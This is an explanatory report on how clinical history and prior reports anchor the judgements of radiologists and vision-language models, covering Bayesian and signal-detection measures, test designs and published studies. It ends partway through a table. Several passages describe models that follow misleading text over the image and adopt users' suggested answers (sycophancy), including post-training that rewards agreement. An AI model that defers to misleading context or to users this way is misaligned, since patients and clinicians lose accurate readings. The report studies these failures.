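# Anchoring on clinical history and prior reports in radiologists and AI models

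## Clinical context, anchoring and what "inherit" could mean

Radiologists interpret medical images together with written information about the patient, such as symptoms, past illnesses, the reason for the scan and, often, reports on earlier scans. This is part of the clinical context, which is everything a radiologist learns about the case from outside the current image. Context usually improves a reading, but sometimes it draws the radiologist towards a wrong answer, which doctors call anchoring, a term from psychology. AI models that process images and text together now receive the same written material, and misleading text can lead them to wrong answers too. The claim that models inherited this weakness from humans could mean several different things.

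In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old man comes to hospital with a fever and a cough. His doctor requests a chest X-ray and writes "pneumonia?" on the form. The X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, consistent with pneumonia. It also shows a nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer, near the top of the left lung. The nodule was visible on an X-ray from the year before, but the radiologist missed it and reported clear upper lungs. Today's radiologist has both the request, which gives a reason to study the lung base, and the old report, which gives a reason to pass quickly over the upper lungs.

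Similar cases have been published. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* (Haddad, Salame and Tack, 2023) describes a 79-year-old man on dialysis with a persistent cough and repeated pneumonias. Three chest films spanning two months showed a dense round object over his right main bronchus, but it went unreported until his clinician noticed it. It was a metal dental crown, which he had probably inhaled. Haddad and colleagues attribute the first omission to a simple error of judgement and the next two to the influence of the earlier reports. That is plausible, though the reports would look the same if each reading had dismissed the object independently. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who had repeated neck scans after cancer of the larynx. The scans included the tops of his lungs,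 where successive reports noted the same old scarring. A nodule grew inside the scarring, but radiologists relied on the previous reports and overlooked it until it was large. A biopsy then showed lung cancer.

### What a radiologist receives, and what a model receives

Professional guidance in Britain and the United States supports giving radiologists the clinical history and earlier reports, even though these can anchor their reading. British regulations on medical radiation oblige whoever requests a scan to supply an adequate and accurate history and a clear clinical question, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025). The College also wants the patient's imaging history and earlier reports to be available. It warns that an interpretation may be wrong if the referral details are "deficient, absent or misleading",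 and recommends copying the referrer's text into the report in case someone has to review the reading later. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, asks for pertinent signs and symptoms and describes a specific question as helpful, because such information guides the choice of scan and makes the report more relevant. It treats comparison with relevant earlier examinations and reports as part of the radiologist's job.

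The clinical history and prior reports are the two kinds of context that matter most here. The clinical history is the information the referring doctor supplies about symptoms, past illness and the reason for the scan. A prior report is the written interpretation of an earlier scan of the same patient.

Missing context also causes errors. Onder and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman with a worsening cough, whose scan a radiologist interpreted as leftover tumour with scarring from radiotherapy. The referring doctor replied that she had never had cancer or radiotherapy, but had breathed a lot of smoke from burning biomass. The radiologist looked again and changed the diagnosis to smoke-related scarring of the airways. The classification of radiological errors that Onder and colleagues use has separate categories for failing to compare a scan with earlier examinations and for trusting earlier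 reports too much.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can be given much the same information as a radiologist. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur et al., 2024) describes a model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report. The model receives the current frontal and lateral films, the previous frontal film, the prior report, and three sections of the current report: Indication (why the doctor wanted the scan), Technique and Comparison. An image encoder turns each film into a series of numerical tokens, and a small adapter network converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words. The films and texts then go into a single prompt, from which the language model generates the findings. If a section is missing, the prompt contains "N/A" in its place.

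Studies differ in which images and text they give the model. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), the smaller version of Google's medical model MedGemma received one frontal film and the text of the Indication, Technique and Comparison sections, which the prompt introduced as "pre-filled sections of the report that you can consider". In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), the larger MedGemma received frontal films, any lateral films, and the Indication or History text under the label "Reason". Scores for film interpretation therefore often measure how well a model interprets films with the history attached.

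Developers are moving this design towards clinical use. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, which was built at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic from 2.4 million chest X-ray studies. MAIRA-X takes account of earlier films and reports when it drafts a new report. The company Harrison.ai announced in late November 2026 that its drafting software analyses the current image alongside prior images, the clinical history and prior reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The FDA has not cleared the product, which remains investigational.

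A radiologist can look at the new image before reading anything, and can open the old film or telephone the referrer if the old report seems doubtful, but a model in a standard set-up gets whatever the surrounding software puts in the prompt. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, note that this material may be out of date, belong to another patient, summarise the record inaccurately, or come from an unchecked draft. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, point out that hospital software increasingly retrieves records and adds them to the prompt automatically. Both groups found that misleading text can override the image.

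### Anchoring in the laboratory and in the clinic

The term anchoring goes back to an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subject to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subject first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than this number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. A 55-point difference between two arbitrary numbers therefore produced a 20-point difference between the median estimates, about 36% as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

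An anchor can also come from the subject's own unfinished calculation. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first three multiplications give 1,680 in the descending version but only 24 in the ascending one. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explained both experiments by proposing that people start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little.

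The wheel's number is worthless as evidence, so any movement towards it is a mistake. But the doctor who wrote "pneumonia?" on a referral has seen the patient, and a radiologist who ignored the question would be discarding information. Anchoring on clinical context therefore has to mean moving a judgement towards the context by more than the evidence in it justifies, and working out how much it justifies takes some probability theory. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* similarly defines anchoring as setting one's estimate, after new data, "inappropriately close to a starting value". One of its examples concerns emergency patients whom doctors send home from the low-acuity area but would have admitted from the high-acuity area. The article treats the location as irrelevant, but a triage nurse chose it, presumably for a reason, so it may be evidence about the patient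 in a way the wheel's number is not.

Doctors use the word "anchoring" more loosely than psychologists do. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, it means that a radiologist fixes on an early impression and discounts whatever conflicts with it, so the anchor is the radiologist's own opinion. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* also counts triage labels, preliminary test results and other clinicians' first impressions as anchors. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of mammography, attributes many cases of anchoring to overreliance on previous reports. The difference matters when designing a test because an experimenter can add or remove a report, but not the impression a radiologist forms in the first second of looking.

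Related biases and errors can also lead a radiologist to miss the nodule. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a diagnosis one already holds and ignore evidence against it. For example, a radiologist who has settled on pneumonia searches the lung base for more signs of infection. Satisfaction of search is the tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality, as when the radiologist finds the hazy patch and stops before reaching the nodule. Alliterative error, which radiologists also call satisfaction of report, is repeating a mistake because it appeared in an earlier report, such as again describing the upper lungs as clear. Anchoring on the prior report can cause this error if the radiologist sees the spot but, with the old report in mind, underestimates how suspicious it is. The error can also occur if the radiologist never examines that part of the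 film properly.

The literature uses these labels inconsistently. Radiopaedia, an online reference work for radiologists, classes alliterative bias as a type of confirmation bias, while the mammography review discusses the same reliance on old reports under anchoring. *Let us talk about mistakes* lists anchoring and alliterative bias separately. *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), uses "diagnostic momentum" for the uncritical adoption of a diagnosis from a prior report, and reserves "alliterative bias" for the influence of information that sounds similar to the correct diagnosis. David Larson, a Stanford radiologist quoted in the article, acknowledges that not all of these phenomena necessarily meet the strict definition of a cognitive bias. A study's label is therefore a poor guide to its content, and checking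 what the experimenters changed and measured is safer.

### Where a model could acquire the tendency

To build these systems, developers first pretrain a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, most of them written by people. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that users like. To make a vision-language model, developers also connect an image encoder and train the combined model on images with accompanying text, which in radiology are mostly films and their reports.

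Anchoring could enter at any of these stages. Pretraining documents contain many human judgements, some anchored. Post-training may reward a model for agreeing with what the user has just told it. Training on radiology reports carries a more direct risk, because the radiologists had usually seen the history and the prior report before writing. If a radiologist copied a mistake from the old report into the new one, a model trained to produce the new report with the old one in its prompt learns to repeat such mistakes.

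It is hard to tell how often that happens in training data. When nine radiologists reviewed a sample of studies for Sharma and colleagues, about 15% of the original, human-written reports contained at least one error. That figure gives little idea of how many mistakes had passed from one report to the next, because it covers errors of every kind and the reviewers often disagreed. For more than four in five of the errors and omissions flagged, only one of the three reviewers on the case had objected.

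Researchers cannot tell which training stage caused a bias by studying only the finished model. They have to compare it with its base model, and even that can mislead, because post-training may bring out a tendency that was already latent. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) therefore swapped the post-training data between models, and concluded that pretraining is the main influence on the models' cognitive biases.

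### Three claims in one word

Someone who states that models inherit human anchoring may be claiming resemblance, equivalence or origin.

Resemblance means that a model's answers shift towards an anchor, as people's do. To test for it, an experimenter asks the same question with and without the anchor. In one example, Itzhak and colleagues ask what level of resources to allocate to a purpose. In the anchored version, they first ask whether the allocation should be more than 74%. They rescale the difference between the average answers to lie between −1 and 1, where a positive value means a shift in the direction psychologists expect of people. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate prices and concluded that anchors influence them "like humans". A shift in the expected direction is enough to support that phrase.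 But text added to a chest film may be real evidence, so the experimenter must also show that the answer moved too far.

To be equivalent to people, a model must shift by about as much as they do, under the same conditions. The wheel of fortune moved people's estimates by roughly 36% of the distance between the anchors. A model that moved by 5% or 95% would shift in the same direction as people, but not by a similar amount. Takenami and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were less prone to anchoring. Only an experiment on people could show whether longer deliberation also helps them in the same negotiation. In radiology, a prior report might have more pull when the film is ambiguous, and its pull might depend on who wrote it. To test this in both radiologists and models, they must work on the same cases, with the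 same context and the same answer scale.

"Inherit" in the sense of origin means that the model anchors because it learned from text by people who anchor. Similar behaviour can't establish this, and neither can tracing the bias to pretraining. Later passages in ordinary documents mostly agree with earlier ones, so a network trained to predict text may learn to rely on what came before even if none of the writers ever anchored. A vision-language model might also follow the report because it extracts little information from the image. Restrepo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such reliance to training data dominated by text. To show that the bias came from human anchoring, researchers would have to vary how much anchored judgement the training text contains and test whether the model's bias changes accordingly.

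Equivalence implies resemblance, but equivalence and origin can each occur without the other. Post-training might amplify a mild tendency learned from human writing far beyond anything seen in people, or a model might match people closely for unrelated reasons. Which claim matters depends on the decision. *Let us talk about mistakes* advises radiologists who want to avoid repeating old errors to make their own interpretation before reviewing anyone else's. Anyone who expects the same advice to work on a model is assuming equivalence, while a developer who removes anchored judgements from the training data is assuming that the model's anchoring originated there. A hospital deciding whether to give old reports to its software doesn't need to settle either question, provided it knows how much the reports change the software's answers and whether that is more than they should.

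## Separating anchoring from sound use of the history

Bayes' rule determines how far clinical context should move a radiologist's or a model's judgement. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that the patient does not. A 10% chance of disease means odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

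The prior odds express the pretest probability, which is the chance of disease before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of disease unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The posttest probability is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

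Suppose a hazy patch at the lung base is three times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. For a patient with a pretest probability of 10%, the patch raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/9, a probability of 25%. For a patient whose fever and cough already make pneumonia 40% likely, it raises the odds from 2/3 to 2, a probability of 67%. A radiologist who had to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" should therefore read the same film as "no pneumonia" in the first patient and "pneumonia" in the second (assuming the patch is equally strong evidence in both). *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* gives the example of a coughing patient with known cancer, whose lung shadows could be either metastasis or inflammation. The image is about as likely under one diagnosis as the other, so the radiologist has to use prior knowledge to choose between them.

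The rule also limits how much true and relevant context should change an estimate. *Using Bayes' rule in diagnostic testing* (Johnson, 2017) describes a young woman with breathlessness and no risk factors for a clot in the lungs, whose pretest probability is below 2%. The D-dimer blood test detects about 99% of clots in the deep veins, but it is also positive in about 60% of people without one. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, and raises her probability to about 3.4%. In one such case, doctors ordered a CT scan, a radiologist reported clots, and the patient had a bleed in the brain while taking a blood thinner. A later review disputed the reading. Johnson does not discuss whether the blood test influenced the radiologist, but anyone who let the positive D-dimer raise their suspicion to 30% before looking at the scan would have anchored, even though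 the result was reported accurately.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure anchoring. Dividing a reader's odds with the context by the same reader's odds without it gives the likelihood ratio that the reader has, in effect, assigned to the context. Suppose the correct ratio for a prior report is 5, and a reader's estimate without the report is 10%. Correct use of the report would raise that estimate to 36%. A reader who moves to 60% has anchored, because that change implies a ratio of 13.5. A reader who stops at 18% has made too little use of the report, because that change implies a ratio of about 2.

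### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader can weigh each document correctly on its own and still reach the wrong probability if the documents share a source. Suppose the report with a likelihood ratio of 5 lists a suspected tumour, and the new referral does too, but only because the referring doctor read the report. Once the reader has counted the report, the referral has a ratio of 1, and the correct probability is still 36%. A reader who multiplies by 5 twice gets odds of 25/9, a probability of 74%. The reader should weight each new source by its likelihood ratio given everything already counted. If the referring doctor had also examined the patient and found something that doubled the odds, the correct probability would be 53%.

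*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a similar error in conversations with chatbots. A user states a hypothesis and asks for evidence, and the chatbot generates examples as if the hypothesis were true. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but treats the examples as independent evidence from the world, so the user's own belief seems to be confirmed. The same mistake can occur with medical records, because one radiologist's opinion can reappear in the referral, a discharge letter and a software summary. A test of anchoring should therefore record where each statement came from as well as whether it is correct.

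### Why more positive readings prove nothing

Most experiments record only whether readers call a film normal or abnormal. If readers call more films abnormal after seeing a worrying history, it doesn't follow that the history biased them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, explains why.

The theory assumes that each film gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. The amounts form one bell curve for healthy patients and another, further to the right, for diseased patients. The curves are usually assumed to be equally wide. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the reader can tell the groups apart. The reader says "abnormal" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Moving the criterion to the left raises sensitivity (the share of diseased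 patients called abnormal) and lowers specificity (the share of healthy patients called normal). It doesn't change d′, because the curves stay where they are.

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the best criterion is the point where the posterior odds equal 1. At a distance x to the right of the midpoint between the peaks, the likelihood ratio is e^(d′x). Multiplying this by the prior odds p/(1 − p), setting the product to 1 and solving for x gives the best position:

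x = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

At a pretest probability of 50%, the best criterion is at the midpoint, and for rarer diseases it is further to the right. If a reader has a d′ of 2 and the history implies a pretest probability of 10%, the best criterion is 1.10 above the midpoint, where sensitivity is 46% and specificity is 98%. If the history implies 40%, the best criterion is 0.20 above the midpoint, where sensitivity is 79% and specificity is 89%. On a set of 100 diseased and 100 healthy films, this reader would call about 48 abnormal with the first history and 90 with the second, even though the reader is unbiased in both cases. Johnson notes that in practice a radiologist's threshold depends on the expectation of disease, which depends strongly on the history.

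Experimenters can estimate both quantities from the hit rate, which is another name for sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint. Multiplying a criterion shift by d′ gives the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the reader has assigned to the history. In the example, c falls by 0.90, and 0.90 × 2 is 1.8, the natural logarithm of 6. This shift is the right size because going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by 6. A larger shift would be anchoring, while a smaller one would mean that the reader had underused the history. In laboratory detection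 tasks, people usually shift too little when targets become more common, though they move the criterion in the right direction.

In medicine, misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Missing a cancer, for example, is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust their criterion to account for these differences. If a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion drops by ln(k)/d′. A low criterion on its own could therefore reflect caution. This shift cancels out when experimenters compare the same reader with and without a history, unless the history also changes the relative harm of the two errors, for example by revealing that the patient is too frail for treatment.

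A history can also change d′. Given the history "pain over the left fifth rib," the radiologist knows where to look and may detect a faint fracture more easily. If an old report leads the radiologist to skip the upper lungs, a nodule there becomes harder to detect, and changing the criterion cannot make up for the loss.

### A test that can tell the two apart

The most direct test keeps the image fixed and changes only the material that comes with it.

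| What the reader gets | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| Image alone | Establishes what the reader can find without help |
| Image and true context | Measures the benefit of context that deserves trust |
| Image and irrelevant context | Detects movement that no evidence could justify |
| Image and misleading context | Measures the pull of a known wrong answer, the lure |
| Context alone | Measures how much of the answer comes from the text |

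MC-CXR, a set of chest X-ray tests built by Lee and colleagues, follows much of this plan. For each of 240 films, a radiologist confirmed one finding and chose a plausible wrong finding as the lure. The radiologist then wrote true and misleading versions of the referral text, the prior report and a preliminary note. The misleading versions pointed to the lure but kept other details, such as the side of the body and the severity. Models picked one of 12 labels. Because the lure is the same in every misleading version of a case, the experimenters can distinguish a model that switched to the suggested finding from one whose answers merely became unstable. The set doesn't include irrelevant text or a text-only control.

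Without a text-only control, good performance can be mistaken for good use of the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked several models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest films. A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, more than two of the models that also received the films. They also replaced films with ones that had the opposite answer. Even the four systems that did use the image left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged after the swap. When a model follows misleading text, the reason may therefore be that it fails to use the image properly.

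Irrelevant context is hard to write. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) used clearly irrelevant context, placing a sentence about the number on a slot machine before an unrelated factual question, such as Gandhi's age at death. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five "irrelevant" reports to a chest film, including reports on a knee, a wrist and the brain. But one of the five described an earlier chest film that contradicted the current one. They also had GPT-5 write all the reports as normal when the current film was abnormal, and as abnormal when it was normal. A run of normal results is weak evidence of good health, and an earlier normal chest film is somewhat stronger evidence. The condition therefore mixes irrelevance with contradiction, so some change in the answers could be justified.

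A reader who reasons correctly will sometimes follow misleading context. In the earlier example, the patient has a pretest probability of 10% and a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3. The image alone raises the probability to 25%, so the reader says "no disease". A credible report in favour of the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 5, then raises it to 62.5%, and the reader should change the answer. If the patient is in fact healthy, correct reasoning has turned a right answer into a wrong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, because the model had no access to the true answer. By that standard, a single switch towards misleading context doesn't establish anchoring.

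One solution is to give the context a known value. Some of Shapira and colleagues' prompts included the track record of a claim's source, such as the percentage of previous questions it had answered correctly. If a source is right 80% of the time in both diseased and healthy patients, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the experimenter can check whether readers give it more weight than that. For real prior reports, researchers would have to estimate the ratio from how often such reports prove right, and it would vary with the hospital, the finding and the age of the report.

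Another solution is to check a reader's final answer against the reader's own stated beliefs. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for the probability of an outcome, the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not, and finally the probability of the outcome given the evidence. They use the earlier answers to calculate what the last one should be. For example, a model might estimate that a patient has a 10% chance of disease and that a positive report appears in 50% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. Its final answer should be 36%, so an answer of 60% would be 24 points too high. The method needs no ground truth, but it tests only consistency, so a model that vastly overestimates how informative every report is would pass if it updated accordingly.

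Atwell and colleagues also attribute the same opinion either to the user or to an unnamed third party. The difference between the two results isolates the effect of the opinion coming from the user. A radiology experiment could similarly attribute the same report to a senior colleague or to an unnamed radiologist, though seniority may be a legitimate reason to give a report more weight.

Finally, the test needs cases in which the context should change the answer, as it did when a referring doctor explained that a patient had inhaled smoke and never had cancer. Otherwise a reader who ignores all context gets the best score. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggested answers, half of which were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from a user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet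 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Neither model discriminated very well between the two kinds of source, but a test that measured only resistance to users would rate Opus 5 much higher. Lee and colleagues' true contexts meet only part of the need for such cases, because their main measures start from films that the model already reads correctly, so the context has nothing to correct.

Running the test on people takes more care because a radiologist may remember a film from an earlier reading, whereas a model can start each reading with no memory of the last. Experimenters can assign different versions of a case to different radiologists, or leave a long gap between readings. They also need to repeat some readings with nothing changed, because both people and models may change their answers for no apparent reason.

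### What each measure leaves out

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy, which is the share of correct answers with the context minus the share without it. This change can be zero even when the context affects many answers, for example if it corrects ten and makes ten others wrong. It also depends on how often the experimenter supplies false context. If most reports in a test set are misleading, readers will lose accuracy by relying on them as much as they should in a hospital, where most reports are presumably correct.

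A reader's accuracy may improve even if the reader gets no more information from the image. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) examined ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, which readers interpreted with or without the earlier mammogram. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 4.6% higher when readers could see the mammogram. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. But the treating doctor has the mammogram result in either case, and when the researchers combined that result with both sets of ultrasound readings, the difference became much smaller. Most of the apparent improvement had come from information the doctor already had. A doctor who combined the assisted reading with the mammogram as if the two were independent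 would count the mammogram twice.

Accuracy also depends on which answer the experimenter treats as correct. When Restrepo and colleagues swapped the film and kept the text, they still scored answers against the original label, which matched the text. GPT-5's accuracy of 0.82 in that condition therefore means it usually followed the text over the film.

Lure selection is the share of answers that match the wrong answer suggested by the misleading context. It needs a baseline because some readers would choose a plausible lure even without that context. Lee and colleagues report a related measure, the context-aligned error rate, which is the share of right-to-wrong switches that landed on the lure. With 11 wrong labels available, random switching would land on the lure about 9% of the time. The rate measures the direction of the errors but not their number, so a model that switched from right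 to wrong in only two of 200 cases, both times to the lure, would score 100%. If the only options are "normal" and "abnormal", every error on a misleading case matches the lure, so the rate can't distinguish attraction to the lure from general confusion.

The negative flip rate measures how often right answers become wrong when the context changes, but researchers calculate it in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which used it to compare old and new versions of a model, divides the number of flips by all cases. Others divide by only the cases that were initially right. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 cases right, then gets 30 of those wrong when the context changes, while model B gets 40 right, then gets 20 of those wrong. Model A has the higher rate across all cases (30% against 20%), but model B has the higher rate across initially right cases (50% against 33%). Dividing by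 all cases measures the overall damage from changing the context, while dividing by initially right cases measures how fragile a correct answer is.

Restrepo and colleagues print the second formula, but their figures do not fit it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.17 when they replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, so at least 66% of all cases went from right to wrong, or about 80% of those it first got right. The reported rate is 0.660, which matches the first formula. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.65, so its reported rate of 0.619 is slightly too low for either formula. Anyone who reads these rates as shares of initially correct answers will probably underestimate how many the text overturned.

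Lee and colleagues' switch-to-wrong rate uses the second denominator, which leaves 20 to 86 cases per model in their data. The model with 20 got 8.3% of the films right, the rate expected from guessing among 12 labels, and correct guesses are easily lost whatever the context. True context also caused switches, in 28.8% of cases on average, so the rate for misleading context overstates the effect of the misleading content itself. With the referral text, for instance, the models switched in 45.6% of cases when it was misleading and in 31.3% when it was genuine, a difference of about 14 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because some of the genuine referrals may not have pointed clearly to the right finding.

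When a model gives probabilities, researchers can measure shifts too small to change its answer. Owusu and Feldman add up the size of the change in probability for each of nine possible answers and halve the total. This measure counts movement in any direction, so they checked direction separately. In the instruction-tuned models, between 78% and 86% of the shifts after a high number went towards it, but only 50% to 64% of the shifts after a low number did. At 50%, the low number changed the probabilities but not in a consistent direction.

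A difference-in-differences compares two effects of context. If a misleading report raises errors from 10% to 40% under ordinary instructions, and from 15% to 30% after a warning, the effects are 30 and 15 points, so the warning has reduced the effect by 15 points. That figure omits the higher starting error rate under the warning, and it depends on the scale. The finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised one patient's probability by 15 points and another's by 27, so a comparison in percentage points would suggest that it influenced the second reader more, although both readers gave it the same weight. The two effects are equal in log odds, which makes that the better scale when the starting points differ.

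### Anchoring as a saving of effort

Bayes' rule ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, and some psychologists see this as a reason not to call anchoring irrational. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) models estimation as a series of small adjustments from a starting value. With unlimited time, the estimates would settle on what Bayes' rule recommends. But they become reasonably accurate long before that, so someone with limited time may do best to stop early, while the estimate is still too close to the starting value.

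A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off between error and effort. Suppose the starting value is 40 units from the best estimate, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the effort of each adjustment counts as 4 units of error. The total is 40 with no adjustments, then 24, 18, 17 and 18.5 after one, two, three and four. It is best to stop after three, which leaves an error of 5 in the direction of the anchor. If the effort of each adjustment counted as only 1 unit, it would be best to make five, leaving an error of 1.25. People should therefore anchor more when thinking takes more effort. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which time pressure, mental load and alcohol all reduced adjustment, and reports that its model accounts for ten known features of anchoring.

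Even if the argument is right that stopping early is a sensible policy, the resulting answer can still be wrong. An estimate that stops 5 units short is still 5 units off, and a sensible use of the radiologist's time doesn't help a patient whose nodule goes unreported. This report defines anchoring by the judgement and the evidence for it, so the definition applies whether or not the reader had a good reason to stop. The argument also assumes that people choose their anchors reasonably. That is plausible for a number that someone works out, and usually for a prior report, but not for a report that software has attached to the wrong patient. The policy is also only as good as the way it weighs time against errors. Saving a few seconds on each film could justify an occasional trivial error, but hardly a missed cancer.

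Paying people for accuracy is a more direct test of whether they anchor to save effort, because if they do, they should adjust more when paid. Lieder and colleagues report that payment increases adjustment from anchors people generate themselves, but has typically failed to reduce the influence of anchors supplied by someone else, which include clinical context. They explain this using later experiments in which motivation increased adjustment only if people knew which way to adjust. A radiologist who doubts a prior report often won't know whether it overstates or understates the findings. In that case, anchoring could still be a way to save effort, but asking the radiologist to try harder may achieve little.

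Owusu and Feldman suggest that a similar trade-off between uncertainty and computation might explain anchoring in language models. In the six models they tested, the slot-machine number moved the answers less when the model had been more certain beforehand, and the accuracy of its original answer made no difference. People also anchor more when they are unsure. But the experiment scored a fixed list of answers without letting the models reason first, so they could not have saved computation by stopping early. A better test would use a model that can write out its reasoning before answering, so that experimenters could vary how much it writes and see whether the anchor affects its answers less when it writes more.

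## How clinical history changes radiologists' readings

Researchers have compared radiologists' readings with and without clinical history since the 1960s, usually by having the same people read the same images twice. History improved accuracy in most of these experiments. The evidence of harm comes mainly from experiments in which researchers supplied misleading histories, changed how often disease appeared in the surrounding cases, or presented a random number as a colleague's opinion. Very few researchers measured how strong the history was as evidence, so it is often unclear whether radiologists gave it too much weight.

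### The evidence that history helps

Three systematic reviews found that history usually helps. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) collected 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted tests with and without clinical information. Accuracy improved overall, and no study found a significant loss. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from 20 studies, 16 of which examined accuracy. Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 22 studies. History improved performance in 15 of them, made no significant difference in six and reduced performance in one, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* The reviews probably include many of the same experiments, so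 they are not independent confirmations.

The benefit may also be smaller in hospitals than in some experiments. Ten of the studies that Loy and Irwig collected used patients' actual histories, and six used invented ones. The improvement was smaller with the actual histories, presumably because an invented history can point more clearly to the abnormality than a busy doctor's note.

An experiment by Doubilet and Herman (1981), summarised in a review by Castillo and colleagues, found an especially large effect. Readers interpreted seven chest films containing eight abnormalities, once with an unrelated history and once with a history that suggested the abnormality. They reported 38% of the abnormalities with the unrelated histories and 84% with the suggestive ones. They also reported nine abnormalities that the history suggested but the films did not contain. If the readers' ability to tell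 abnormal from normal stayed the same, their criterion for reporting an abnormality must have loosened by 1.30 standard deviations. For a reader with a d′ of 2, this is equivalent to giving the history a likelihood ratio of about 13. But some of the improvement may have come from better detection, and the review gives no specificity figures that could distinguish this from a change in criterion.

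Sensitivity and specificity are both available for three other comparisons. Sarwar and colleagues (2014) had seven radiologists look for subtle fractures on 226 foot X-rays, first with a written history and later with a drawing that marked the painful spot. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared head CT scans whose requests mentioned signs of stroke with scans whose requests did not. Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, had three radiologists search the CT scans of 84 patients for tumours, first without clinical information and then, at least three months later, with the details from the request except any suspected diagnosis. In the table, d′ and the criterion c are calculated from sensitivity and specificity with the standard formulas.

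| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot fractures (Sarwar) | 67% to 73% | 93% to 94% | 1.92 to 2.17 | 0.52 to 0.47 |
| Stroke on CT (Mullins) | 38% to 52% | 89% to 96% | 0.92 to 1.80 | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| Primary tumours on CT (Schön) | 73% to 83% | 92% to 98% | 1.99 to 3.10 | 0.39 to 0.58 |

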